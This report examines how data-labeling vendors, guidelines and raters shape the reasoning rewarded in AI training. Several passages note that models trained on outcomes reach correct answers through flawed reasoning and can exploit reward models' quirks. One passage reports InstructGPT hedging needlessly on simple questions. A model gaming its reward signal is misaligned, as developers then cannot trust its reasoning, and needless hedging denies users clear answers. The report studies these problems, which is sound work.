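# How commercial data-labeling vendors shape which AI reasoning gets rewarded

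## How raters' approval becomes a training signal, and who sells it

Commercial data-labeling vendors sell human judgment to laboratories, the developers that train AI models. When a laboratory places an order, the vendor recruits people, gives them written guidelines, and pays them to compare, correct or write the material a model learns from. Platforms call these people annotators, labelers, taskers or experts; this report calls them all raters. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the largest vendors. A growing part of their business concerns reasoning in fields such as mathematics, law and medicine, where raters judge both a model's answer and how the model reached it. Someone has to decide what counts as good reasoning before it can be rewarded, and that may be the laboratory, the vendor or the rater.

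A rater's taste can enter when two correct solutions reason differently, as they can in counting the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. One solution subtracts the 50 multiples of 2 and the 20 multiples of 5, then adds back the 10 multiples of 10 because they were subtracted twice, which gives 100 − 50 − 20 + 10 = 40. Another uses the fact that a number is divisible by neither exactly when it ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9. Each of the ten runs of ten numbers contains four of these, which also gives 40.

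A program that compares the final answer with 40 gives both solutions full marks. A rater who has to pick the better one needs another criterion, and she could choose either without making a mistake. She may prefer the last-digit solution because it is short and easy to check. If her guidelines tell her to favour methods that generalise, she should pick subtraction, which also works for 3 and 7, where last digits don't help.

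*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Steve Coyne, 2026) describes four steps by which her choice then affects the model. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard technique for training on people's preferences.) First, raters rank outputs by some criterion. Second, if several raters judged the same outputs, someone combines their verdicts, for instance by majority. Third, the laboratory uses the result to train a reward model, which learns to score any new output as the raters would have. Fourth, the laboratory adjusts the original model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly.

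One rater's preference for last digits will probably disappear in the process. A preference that thousands of raters share, because they all read the same sentence in the guidelines or passed the same entrance test, is more likely to reach the model. The model would then use last digits more often, even though no rater had found anything wrong with subtraction.

### Rewarding answers and rewarding steps

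Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final result, while process supervision rewards it for the individual steps that lead there. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) defines a reward model for each. An outcome reward model takes a question and a complete response and returns the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model takes the question, the steps so far and the next step, and returns the probability that the next step is correct.

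Outcome supervision and step-by-step labeling give different results when a model reaches the right answer by luck. Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are multiples of neither 2 nor 5. It subtracts 50 for the multiples of 2, then 10 for the multiples of 5, and arrives at 40. There are actually 20 multiples of 5, but the model also doesn't add back the 10 multiples of 10, so the two errors cancel. Outcome supervision rewards this solution in full, while a person labeling steps would stop at the false count.

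*Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI paper by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, reports that models trained on outcomes regularly reach correct answers through incorrect reasoning in logical tasks. The researchers see a safety risk in this, because a final result is only a proxy for the behavior developers want, and in the worst case a model learns to exploit the proxy. Process supervision directly rewards a "human-endorsed" chain of thought. They argue that it should also produce reasoning people can read, because it encourages the model to proceed in ways people approve. Safety measures often reduce performance, an effect known as an alignment tax. In mathematics, process supervision improved performance, so the tax was negative, but the researchers did not know how far this would hold in other domains.

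A step label records that a particular person, working under particular instructions, approved a line of text, so it is also only a proxy for sound reasoning. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that process reward models learn from imperfect supervision, and that a model trained directly against their scores can exploit quirks in them without reasoning any better. If raters tend to approve steps that merely look orderly, a model may earn reward for orderliness alone. The safety case for process supervision therefore depends on the habits raters brought with them or picked up from the vendor.

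### Four products

Pairwise preferences, in which a rater sees two outputs and says which is better, are the simplest thing a vendor sells. The record usually includes the choice but not the reason, so a laboratory that receives a thousand votes for last digits cannot tell whether the raters valued brevity, found subtraction confusing, or followed a rule. The choice can also depend on how the question is worded. Coyne notes a large survey literature in which tiny changes in wording shifted people's answers, and a rater asked "which best fits company policy?" has a different job from one asked "given what you know, is this true?"

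Step labels show where a solution went wrong. The best-documented case is an OpenAI project from 2023, now mainly of historical interest. Raters read solutions that a version of GPT-4 had written to problems from MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, and marked each step positive, negative or neutral. The paper defines these labels in two slightly different ways. In the main text, a positive step is correct and reasonable, a negative step is incorrect or unreasonable, and a neutral step is ambiguous, for example because it is subtly misleading or is a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the appendix on instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step must also make progress towards the solution, and every other step is negative. A correct step that only restates the question is therefore positive under the main text's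 definition and neutral under the appendix's.

The raters produced 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. OpenAI removed quality-control items and labels that raters could not complete, then released the rest as PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Most of the solutions were wrong because the researchers preferred to show raters "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current reward model scored highly despite their incorrect final answers. They chose these because each had to contain a mistake that the reward model had missed. For nearly all the data, raters stopped at the first step they labeled negative.

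OpenAI compared process and outcome supervision by having each reward model select one of many solutions to the same problem, then counting how often the selected solution had the right final answer. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the process reward model's selections were right 78.2% of the time, and the outcome reward model did markedly worse. On recent science and mathematics exams that the underlying model could not have seen, process supervision scored 72.9%, outcome supervision 63.8%, and taking the most common answer 61.3%. An earlier study of grade-school mathematics had found the two methods about equal. Lightman and colleagues attributed the differing results to the amount of step labeling.

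The two large reward models learned from different data, so the comparison between them was not controlled. The researchers ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, and process supervision did better there too, but human labels were too expensive for that experiment, so the large process reward model supplied the labels instead. They also did not train the solution-writing model on the raters' approval. The project shows that step labels help to pick out correct answers, but not that they teach a model to reason as the raters would like.

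OpenAI scored a whole solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, and got its best results by counting neutral steps as positive. If every step has a 95% probability of being correct, a four-step solution scores about 0.81 and an eight-step solution about 0.66. The shorter of two equally valid solutions to the counting problem could therefore score higher, even though no rater had expressed a preference between them.

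Human labels for individual reasoning steps are expensive, so researchers have looked for alternatives. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls human step annotation reliable but hard to scale, and trains a model to check steps by rewarding only its verdicts on final outcomes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned step judge with checks a program can run.

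The third product is the reasoning trace, a sequence of steps that a person writes or repairs for a model to imitate. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, an essay by a research engineer who signs as circe, describes how a friend did this work on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for raters. The friend, a student of mathematics and philosophy, posed a question with a single final answer, and a model that had been given the answer tried to work out the steps leading to it. When the reasoning went wrong, he marked the first faulty line and corrected it, and the model continued from there. Three or four corrections usually produced a sound trace. This is a secondhand account of one person's experience, though circe trains models on such data and so knows the buyer's side.

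A rater who is asked to supply a correct step can also influence which method the solution uses. If the model makes a mistake while counting last digits, the rater can correct the step within that method or write one that switches to subtraction. Both options follow the instruction, and the rest of the trace builds on the step he chooses.

Rubrics, the fourth product, are weighted lists of criteria for scoring an answer, and another model usually does the scoring. CNA's *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview with the vendor's chief executive, describes experts who devise scenarios, tasks and grading rubrics while AI does much of the quality checking. An expert who writes a rubric never sees most of the answers it will be used to grade. In the counting problem, a criterion such as "explains why the multiples of 10 must be added back"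 sounds rigorous but would deny credit to every last-digit solution, since that method never removes the multiples of 10 twice. A single rubric author can decide whether such solutions earn credit in all later answers, whereas a pairwise project would have put the question to many raters.

### From order to dataset

A project begins when a laboratory notices a gap in its model and decides how to describe it. Its order can be very precise. For PRM800K, OpenAI's researchers chose the problems, selected the solutions, set the three labels and decided what raters would see. They gave raters the final answer to help them catch their own misunderstandings, but withheld worked solutions to avoid biasing them towards one path. Raters therefore had no official method to compare with when judging a solution that, for example, reasoned from last digits.

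Other orders leave more for the vendor to work out. Huxiu's *Handshake AI业务一年从零增长至10亿美元收入，转型成AI训练数据服务商* (2026) describes how Handshake, a campus recruiting company that now sells training data, handles a laboratory's request involving oil and gas work. The laboratory finds that its agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, fails at some kind of petroleum work. Handshake has to find people who have done that work and learn from them what it involves. It then reproduces their files, software and tools, and designs tasks with checkable results and scoring standards. The laboratory is buying this knowledge because very little of it is on the public internet. Without that knowledge, the laboratory must find it hard to tell whether the scoring standards describe sound engineering or the habits of the engineers Handshake happened to find.

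The vendor next decides which raters to recruit, and its criteria, such as doctorates, work experience and entrance tests, determine whose idea of a good solution enters the data. OpenAI took part in this selection in 2023. Before the main phase of labeling, each rater answered thirty quality-control questions that researchers had already labeled, and OpenAI admitted only those who agreed with its gold labels at least 75% of the time. During the work, it mixed in ten to twenty more such problems per round, removed raters whose quality fell too far, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

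Guidelines never cover every case, so whoever answers raters' questions during a project is in effect still writing them. Coyne quotes OpenAI's description of InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, in which the researchers wrote the labeling instructions themselves and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. At a vendor, a project manager would naturally do this job, but circe's account of a friend's experience at Outlier suggests that it can go undone. The friend had two hours of unpaid onboarding and an hour's webinar. After that, all his messages got automated replies within a minute, and Outlier forbade raters to talk to one another on the platform. Under such conditions, a rater with an unclear case probably has to guess how the guidelines were meant to apply.

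The rater decides whether a step is reasonable, which of two solutions reads better, or how to repair a line. A reviewer can then overturn the decision. On Outlier, other mathematicians had to approve every prompt and its answer, and about half of raters' tasks were reviews of this kind. At Snorkel AI, software does much of the checking. In both cases, raters who want their work accepted have reason to anticipate a second standard. The vendor can also remove a rater. Outlier closed the friend's account and said it could not give details of the violation, so he could not learn which judgments, if any, had counted against him.

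After the rating is done, people still decide which data to keep and how to record disagreement. OpenAI dropped roughly a quarter of its step labels before training. If six raters in ten prefer last digits, the delivered file can record either a win for last digits or a 60% preference for it. Coyne observes that recording only a win treats the minority as noise. A vendor that delivers only the winning label makes this choice for its customer.

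The evidence for these stages is uneven. OpenAI documented the laboratory's part itself, Huxiu reports what a vendor's chief executive said in an interview, and the account from the rater's side comes through a friend. There is even less public evidence about project managers, who handle the hard cases under the guidelines.

### The market in late 2026

The acknowledgements in OpenAI's step-labeling paper name Scale AI ("the team at Scale") and the many labelers who created PRM800K, which is the paper's only indication of who supplied the raters. Scale has since widened its business. When it announced a new chief executive on 30 July, Scale AI (2026) described its two core businesses as data for frontier models and applications that run on them. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026) lists the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the US Department of Defense among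 Scale's customers. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale in June 2025, and Mint's *The AI startup fueling ChatGPT's expertise is now valued at $10 billion* reported that some other customers then questioned Scale's neutrality.

Edwin Chen founded Surge AI, whose raters work largely through a platform called DataAnnotation, in 2020 with about $2 million of his own savings and no outside investors in its early years, according to VietTimes' *Tỷ phú kín tiếng với triết lý "nuôi dạy AI"*, and built a network of lawyers, doctors, engineers and other qualified people instead of using cheap general labor. Mercor, founded in 2023, began as a recruiting company that screened candidates with AI. Mint put Mercor's workforce at 30,000 contractors in October 2025. Its latest funding round valued the company at $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at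 $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026), and NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports sales figures that Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, posted the same day. Turing also started in recruitment, as a marketplace for software developers.

| Vendor | Figure | Date | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | $29 billion | June 2025; still the latest confirmed value on 1 December 2026 | Valuation implied by Meta's purchase (Sina Finance) |
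| Surge AI | about $24 billion | November 2026 | Estimate by Forbes (NDTV) |
| Mercor | $20 billion | 10 November 2026 | Valuation in a $750 million funding round (CNA) |
| Mercor | $3 billion a year | 10 November 2026 | Gross annualized revenue, by its chief executive's account (NDTV) |
| Handshake | about $1 billion | 31 August 2026 | Revenue of its AI business, by its chief executive's account (Huxiu) |

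The table omits Turing because no dated figure was available. HackerNoon's undated company profile, *Turing.com Stories, Data, Wiki and Company News*, calls the company "Worth 2.2B" but also mentions a valuation cap of $4 billion. For Surge AI, circe's essay gives 2024 revenue of $1.2 billion, a secondhand figure for a private company.

The revenue figures are gross, and most of the money goes to contractors. Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn* (2026), relaying Bloomberg, reported in July that contractors receive 60 to 70% of what Mercor bills. If that share still held in November, Mercor kept between $0.9 billion and $1.2 billion of its $3 billion in billings. Huxiu gives a similar split for Handshake, which keeps about $300 million of its $1 billion. ZDNet Korea's *[AI는 지금] AI가 일자리 뺏는다더니…의사·변호사 몸값 더 뛰었다, 왜?* (2026), citing The Information, put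 Handshake's annualized gross revenue at about $550 million in January and near $1 billion by April.

The way a vendor charges is a weak clue to how much it decides about tasks, rubrics and checking. Mercor and Handshake pass most of each payment on to raters, as a staffing agency would, but Handshake also designs tasks and scoring standards. Snorkel AI, a smaller company valued at $3.5 billion, sells finished datasets instead of billing for labor, so it presumably makes more of these decisions itself.

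Laboratories also share vendors. Outlook Business reported that OpenAI and Anthropic remained Mercor customers after a security breach in March that led Meta to suspend its work with the company. Foody claims to have supplied "every frontier lab". The way a vendor recruits or tests raters could therefore affect several competing models.

### Whose judgment a rating carries

Coyne's three models of the rater's role (his word is "annotator") differ on whether the laboratory may overrule the raters if it looks at the finished data and disagrees with them about the counting problem.

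On the extension model, raters stand in for designers who lack the time to judge every case, and they should answer as the designers would. A rating that departs from the designers' view is an error, and there is no reason to keep it. On the evidence model, raters know something the designers do not, either about a matter of fact or about what some community believes, so a designer who ignores them is ignoring information. On the authority model, raters' choices bind the designers to some degree because of who the raters are, even where no correct answer exists. Coyne thinks a lone rater could hardly have that authority, but a random or representative group might, provided the designers consent to it. He compares such a group to a small legislature.

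The way a project is run can indicate which model it follows. Testing raters against the designers' gold labels suggests extension. Measuring how often raters agree with one another suits both extension and evidence about facts, but it makes little sense for a group meant to represent a divided public. By these signs, InstructGPT was a clear case of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they favored raters who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Coyne reads Anthropic's early work as leaning towards evidence. Its researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement.

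PRM800K is harder to classify. OpenAI again tested raters against its own labels, with a threshold of 75%, which looks like extension. But the number of multiples of 5 below 100 doesn't depend on what OpenAI prefers. Coyne allows for cases like this, where designers may mainly want raters to track an independent standard, and the project should then choose raters for their ability to track it. Whether a step is correct is a question of this kind, while whether it is "reasonable" or makes enough progress is closer to a question about the designers' own standard. When two valid solutions differ only in elegance, there is little for a rater to give evidence about. On Coyne's account, a question that no independent standard settles belongs to extension or to authority.

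Vendors mostly sell expertise, so they present their raters' judgments as evidence. The raters have little claim to authority in Coyne's sense, because workers chosen for their credentials and test scores do not represent the public. Coyne also warns against advertising one model while running another. If a developer says it relied on independent experts but kept only those who agreed with it, responsibility for the result seems to shift to the experts while the developer keeps control.

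The scheme describes designers and raters, but the trade described above involves at least one other party, the vendor. If a project manager at the vendor added the sentence about methods that generalise, a rater who follows it and picks subtraction is applying the vendor's judgment. The laboratory receives a preference for subtraction and cannot tell where it came from unless it asks for the guidelines.

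## The view that vendors only carry out the laboratory's judgment

A laboratory can ask for the guidelines, and often it wrote them. On one view, this means the laboratory decides which reasoning gets rewarded, because it specifies what it wants and pays for judgments that meet the specification. Under this view, a vendor that adds its own preference has failed to deliver what the laboratory bought, as a printer would by rewriting a chapter.

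The laboratory can also enforce its wishes. It can usually catch plain mistakes by checking a small random sample. If 2% of the labels in a large batch are wrong, a check of 200 will find at least one wrong label about 98% of the time. The laboratory can then reject the batch or give its next order to a competitor, so a vendor that depends on repeat orders has good commercial reasons to keep its own opinions out of the data.

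A defender of this view can admit that guidelines leave gaps. Coyne points out that organizations often create roles and delegate some of their authority to them, as governments do with independent agencies. A vendor's project manager who settles an unclear case would then be using discretion that the laboratory has delegated and can take back. On Coyne's extension model, this only adds a link to the chain from designer to rater.

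All this shows that the laboratory has the right to decide, but it can still train a model on a preference it never considered. The view holds in practice only if the specification settles most of the cases raters meet and the laboratory's checks reveal when someone departs from it.

### OpenAI's forty contractors

InstructGPT fits this view most closely, although it dates from 2022 and concerned general helpfulness more than reasoning. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI. These companies supplied candidates and OpenAI chose among them. Its researchers labeled texts for sensitive content and ranked model outputs by overall quality, then measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They also scored each candidate's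 written responses to sensitive prompts on a scale of 1 to 7, and asked which topics or cultural groups the candidate felt able to judge. The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% for agreement and 6 for the writing, and made the final choice subjectively.

OpenAI kept control once work began. It rewrote instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent, and it reversed the main priority. Raters put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but OpenAI asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

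OpenAI's researchers asked raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a proper admission of uncertainty. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions that had a fairly clear answer, and Ouyang and colleagues suspected, but did not test, that this instruction was partly responsible. If they were right, the laboratory's own wording helped teach the model a bad reasoning habit without a vendor adding anything.

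The agreement figures are harder to interpret. Raters who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and researchers in an earlier summarization project had agreed with each other about as often, roughly 73% of the time. If researchers differ that much among themselves, raters have no single laboratory judgment to copy. A 75% cutoff also lets through candidates who consistently disagree with the researchers on one kind of question. Suppose 15 of every 100 test pairs set two valid methods against each other, as in the counting problem. A candidate who disagrees with the researchers on all 15 but agrees with them on 90% of the other pairs scores 76.5% and passes.

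OpenAI hired a second group of raters who took no screening test and produced no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the first group, and preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. Because both groups came from the same vendors, the comparison tests OpenAI's screening and can't show whether it matters whom a vendor sends.

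The researchers devoted a section of the paper to the question "Who are we aligning to?" They first name the raters, who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. They then name themselves, and OpenAI by proxy, because they wrote the instructions. They also include the customers whose prompts went into the training data. They acknowledge that the instructions, who gave them, and the paid setting all influenced the raters' preferences. They mention vendors only as the way OpenAI found its raters.

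That was probably fair for a team of 40. OpenAI kept the group small so that researchers could talk to its members easily. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported, citing an internal document, that OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. Researchers can't answer that many people's questions in one chat room, so someone else must be doing much of the daily interpretation.

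### Foody's "partner"

Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, also says that the laboratories decide. In *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, a Conversations with Tyler episode recorded in October 2025, Tyler Cowen raised studies in which people prefer AI-generated poems that readers with "taste" consider worse. Foody said that Mercor generally thinks about what power users of AI products would want, which sometimes differs from what the top 1% of poetry experts would call good. He said that researchers and product leaders at the laboratories decide how to balance the two, then asked, "how do we act as their partner in defining that?"

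A partner of this kind might only turn the laboratory's answer into a rubric and find people able to apply it, or it might propose the answer itself and wait for the laboratory to approve it. Foody's other remarks are consistent with both. He expected laboratories to differ on whether they follow consensus or a handful of top experts, which leaves the choice with them. But when Cowen asked what data would improve a model's poetry, Foody said he would want people whose writing gains a broad readership, probably more than poets who have spent a long time in school. If Mercor recruits on that basis, it has already favored users' preferences before anyone rates a poem. In the counting problem, a similar preference might favor last digits, which most users can follow, over the method a mathematician might value because it generalizes.

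Mercor also publishes its own test, the AI Productivity Index, or APEX. To build it, Mercor asked experts in fields such as consulting how they spend their time, then had them write matching prompts and rubrics. Foody remarked that researchers improve their models quickly once they have a good test. Laboratories can ignore APEX, but one that trains towards it accepts Mercor's account of good professional work.

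Foody sells to the people he was describing, so he has a reason to tell them they are in charge. He also has a reason to present Mercor as more than a staffing agency, and the word "partner" serves both purposes.

### Google and the skipping rule

GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi, employed raters to evaluate answers from Google's Gemini models, and Google, its client, changed the rules they followed. Until December 2024, raters could skip a prompt if they lacked the critical expertise to rate it, such as in coding or mathematics. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, relaying a TechCrunch report on internal guidance, quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note what they did not know. They could still skip a prompt if much of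 the information was missing or if it contained harmful content requiring special consent forms.

Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses outside their area* reports that GlobalLogic announced a change from Google requiring raters to evaluate responses outside their expertise. One rater objected that skipping had let raters pass such tasks to somebody better qualified. OpenAI had generally told its InstructGPT raters to skip evaluations they lacked the expertise for, so the two developers chose opposite rules, and raters were expected to follow their client's.

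The episode supports the claim that the client sets the rules, but it also gives reason to doubt that this control keeps judgments of reasoning sound. Previously, a rater who could not follow the subtraction method could leave the solution to someone else. Under the new rule, she rates the parts she understands, which might be little more than whether the solution is tidy and reads well. Google's instructions therefore give her personal habits more influence over the rating.

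Google replied that raters also give feedback on style and format, and that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. If Google used the ratings only for measurement, the case is evidence that a client controlled an evaluation, but it is little evidence of what training rewarded. The word "directly" leaves some doubt, because even ratings collected for training usually affect a model only indirectly, through a reward model.

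A GlobalLogic rater who joined in spring 2024 described work that, at least on paper, left little room for her own taste. In a Guardian report reposted in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (2025), she says she chose whichever of two responses better fit the guidelines, then rated it for any violations.

### Instructions from 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence comes mainly from leaks, which are mostly about tone. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, describes instruction guides for contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies to real users. One guide defines an excellent response as helpful, accurate and "clear, natural and appropriately warm". According to Punto Informatico's *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, raters compare four replies, identify at least three points that fit or violate the model's expected behavior, and score each reply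 from 1 (unacceptable) to 7 (hard to improve). They pay special attention to medical, legal or financial answers that lack sources. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* reports that the materials also call for less flattery, fewer emojis and less "AI-speak".

Some of these aims very probably came from OpenAI, which had faced criticism and lawsuits over an earlier model's flattery. It is less clear who turned them into instructions. Punto Informatico reports that the recruitment agency Crossing Hurdles directs the raters to Mercor, which pays them. A guide that circulates in such a chain shows which instructions raters had to apply, but it doesn't prove who wrote each sentence.

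Laboratories' own publications do not always explain how labelers were trained or screened. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, found only broad statements about best practice on this subject in Google's Gemini reports.

Research papers can be more open. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), a paper on training models to plan machine-learning research, includes the guidelines given to an outside annotation service. Raters had to choose the better of two research plans, a task closer to reasoning than anything in Project Lily. The researchers wrote the guidelines and supplied one labeled example. After they caught a rater using a language model during a pilot, they told the service to enforce a strict ban. They also hid instructions in white text that would interfere if a rater copied the task into a chatbot. This fits the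 view, since the client set the rule, found a breach and had the vendor act on it.

### Cases that no rule or sample settles

Even careful instructions leave some decisions to raters. For its final evaluations, OpenAI told InstructGPT raters to prefer truthful and harmless outputs in most cases, but to choose the more helpful output if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine or law. Raters still had to decide what counted as "much" and "slightly". For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested they ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, and it ended the instructions by telling them to use their "best judgment".

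Some clients leave such questions open on purpose. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters compared research reports on four dimensions, using guidelines that did not say how much weight to give each. The researchers wanted to learn how people make these trade-offs themselves. That is a reasonable goal, but it gives whoever recruits the raters some influence over the result.

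The choice of raters can change the result even after the instructions are fixed. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent raters from existing data, and the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Judgments of harm may be less stable than judgments of proofs, so this figure should not be applied to reasoning.

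Checks also catch some departures much more easily than others. The contractors who review OpenAI-related work look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast completion, and Mercor told Cox that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI on a task. Another contractor, who has worked for several AI companies, admitted to sometimes choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output, and a click leaves far fewer clues than a written paragraph. This person doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. But other raters can outvote a bad rating only if they judge the same outputs, and OpenAI had most InstructGPT comparisons labeled by just one contractor each to save money.

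The threat of changing supplier depends on the same checks, because a laboratory has to notice a problem before it can leave a vendor over it. Meta, for example, broke with Mercor over the security breach.

A preference that a vendor gives to all its raters would be harder to notice than sabotage. If a project manager's sentence about methods that generalise leads every rater to pick subtraction every time, the laboratory finds no wrong answers in its sample, and the raters all agree. The laboratory might compare their choices with its own researchers' choices, but if the researchers are evenly split between the two methods, a rater will match a randomly chosen researcher half the time whether the rater always picks subtraction, always picks last digits or tosses a coin. To find the preference, the laboratory would have to count how often each method wins, and it has little reason to do that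 unless it already cares which method its model uses.

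## The view that vendors decide where the laboratory has not

A project manager who tells raters to favor methods that generalise may be doing just what the laboratory pays for. Suppose the laboratory's guidelines ask for the "clearer" of two correct solutions to the counting problem. One rater takes "clearer" to mean shorter and picks the solution that uses last digits, while another takes it to mean better explained and picks the one that uses subtraction. Both write to the project manager, who has three hundred people waiting to start. She tells everyone that the clearer method is the one that would also work for other divisors, which gives the project a rule about reasoning that nobody at the laboratory wrote.

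According to this view, vendors have real authority over what models learn because they rule on questions the laboratory left open. All guidelines leave gaps, and raters still have to return a judgment on most of the cases they open. If they each decide for themselves, they will disagree, and a vendor whose customers measure agreement can't let that go on for long. So someone issues a ruling for the whole project, often the vendor's project manager, because she can answer within the hour. The vendor's answer then appears thousands of times in the data.

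Better-written guidelines would reduce the problem but probably not remove it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that some tasks may have no single correct preference. One user likes a detailed answer that another finds too long, and a cautious answer suits a medical question better than casual conversation. The book sensibly recommends guidelines written for the specific policy where helpfulness conflicts with harmlessness, but someone still has to write them.

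Raters may also have no firm opinion before they receive a ruling. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioral research in which people answered questions without holding a real opinion, or formed a preference on the spot from cues in the context. A rater who has never considered whether a good solution should generalise has little basis for disagreeing with her manager's message, and may soon find subtraction clearer herself.

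A ruling can matter even if it covers a small share of the work. If the guidelines settle 95% of 200,000 comparisons, one message can decide the remaining 10,000. Hiring more raters doesn't reduce its influence. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that shared working conditions can make raters' judgments correlated and so reduce the effective sample size. The same arithmetic applies to a shared instruction. If every pair among n raters has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. With 300 raters and a correlation of 0.1, that is just under 10, and hiring more raters can't raise it above 10. Where a ruling settles the matter outright, the correlation approaches 1, and the average of 300 raters is about as reliable as one rater's judgment.

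The project manager can pass the question on to the laboratory, as defenders of laboratory control will point out, and the two views differ mainly over how often managers do. The laboratory could also reserve some questions for itself in advance. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and running each in the way that suits it, so a laboratory might keep the choice between valid methods and leave formatting to the vendor. But it would have to foresee which words will be ambiguous, and the raters are the first to discover that a word like "clearer" is.

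### A list of permitted websites

The best-documented decision of this kind concerns which sources raters may use. In July 2025 Business Insider obtained a spreadsheet of websites that Surge AI's raters were to use or avoid while helping to fine-tune Anthropic's models. According to the excerpts in *Here’s the List of Websites Gig Workers Used to Fine-Tune Anthropic’s AI* (Price, 2025), the permitted list had more than 120 entries, including Harvard, Yale and eight other American universities, the New England Journal of Medicine, Cambridge University Press and the US National Archives. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports more than 50 banned sites, among them The New York Times, The Wall Street Journal, Reddit, Stanford University and the academic publisher Wiley.

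An Anthropic spokesperson told Business Insider that the list "was created by a third-party vendor without our involvement," in a passage reprinted in beSpacific's *Here's the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic's AI*. Anthropic added that it had not known of the list until that day. Surge declined to comment on who had written it. The evidence is therefore Anthropic's own statement, and Anthropic had a reason to distance itself from the list. The Mayo Clinic, Cornell and Morningstar, all on the permitted list, said they had no agreement with Anthropic to use their material for training. If the denial is true, raters on Anthropic's own project followed a rule that nobody at Anthropic had approved, which would count against the view that laboratories decide what gets rewarded.

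The list governed which sites raters could use when they wrote prompts and answers. Other documents from the project set out aims such as sounding more human, avoiding offensive statements and citing documents more accurately. These are usually classed as matters of content and style. The title of the permitted list, "Example Sites You Can Use", suggests that raters could use other sites too. If so, the bans constrained them more than the permissions did.

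Surge's reason for banning these sites is unclear. Tom's Guide says licensing or copyright is the most likely reason, and notes that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its data. Reliability would hardly explain why Harvard was allowed and Stanford was not. But copyright doesn't explain the list very well either, since many of the permitted sites also restrict use of their content.

A list like this can shape reasoning because it determines what may count as support for a claim. Suppose a rater has to write a model answer on whether a certain drug relieves back pain, and the best evidence is a trial in a Wiley journal, which the list bars her from citing. She may find a page on the Mayo Clinic's site that gives a conclusion but leaves out how many patients took part or how long the researchers followed them. Her answer then argues that the drug works because a respected hospital thinks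 so, and a reviewer who checks it line by line would find no mistake. If she could have used the trial, she could have argued from its size and design and mentioned its weaknesses.

A model that imitates thousands of such answers might learn to defer to institutions when it could have weighed the evidence itself, and to leave out claims whose only good source is a newspaper investigation. The spreadsheet can't show whether Claude learned either habit. Many permitted sources publish original research, so a medical answer could still have relied on a trial in the New England Journal of Medicine.

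Open projects also restrict the evidence raters can use. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a paper on an openly available set of human preferences, includes guidelines that allowed raters to check a model's facts against publicly accessible sources that were not behind a paywall. A rater following this rule could find a true claim unsupported if it appears only in a subscription journal. Because the guidelines are published, anyone who trains on the data can allow for this restriction, which Anthropic, by its own account, could not have done with Surge's list.

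### Eighty-three pages on safety

Earlier the same month, a journalist had found another Surge document in a public Google Doc. *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (Inc., 2025) describes it as 83 pages of instructions for raters who train chatbots on sensitive topics. The document was called "Updated Safety Guidance" and was last updated on 16 July 2024.

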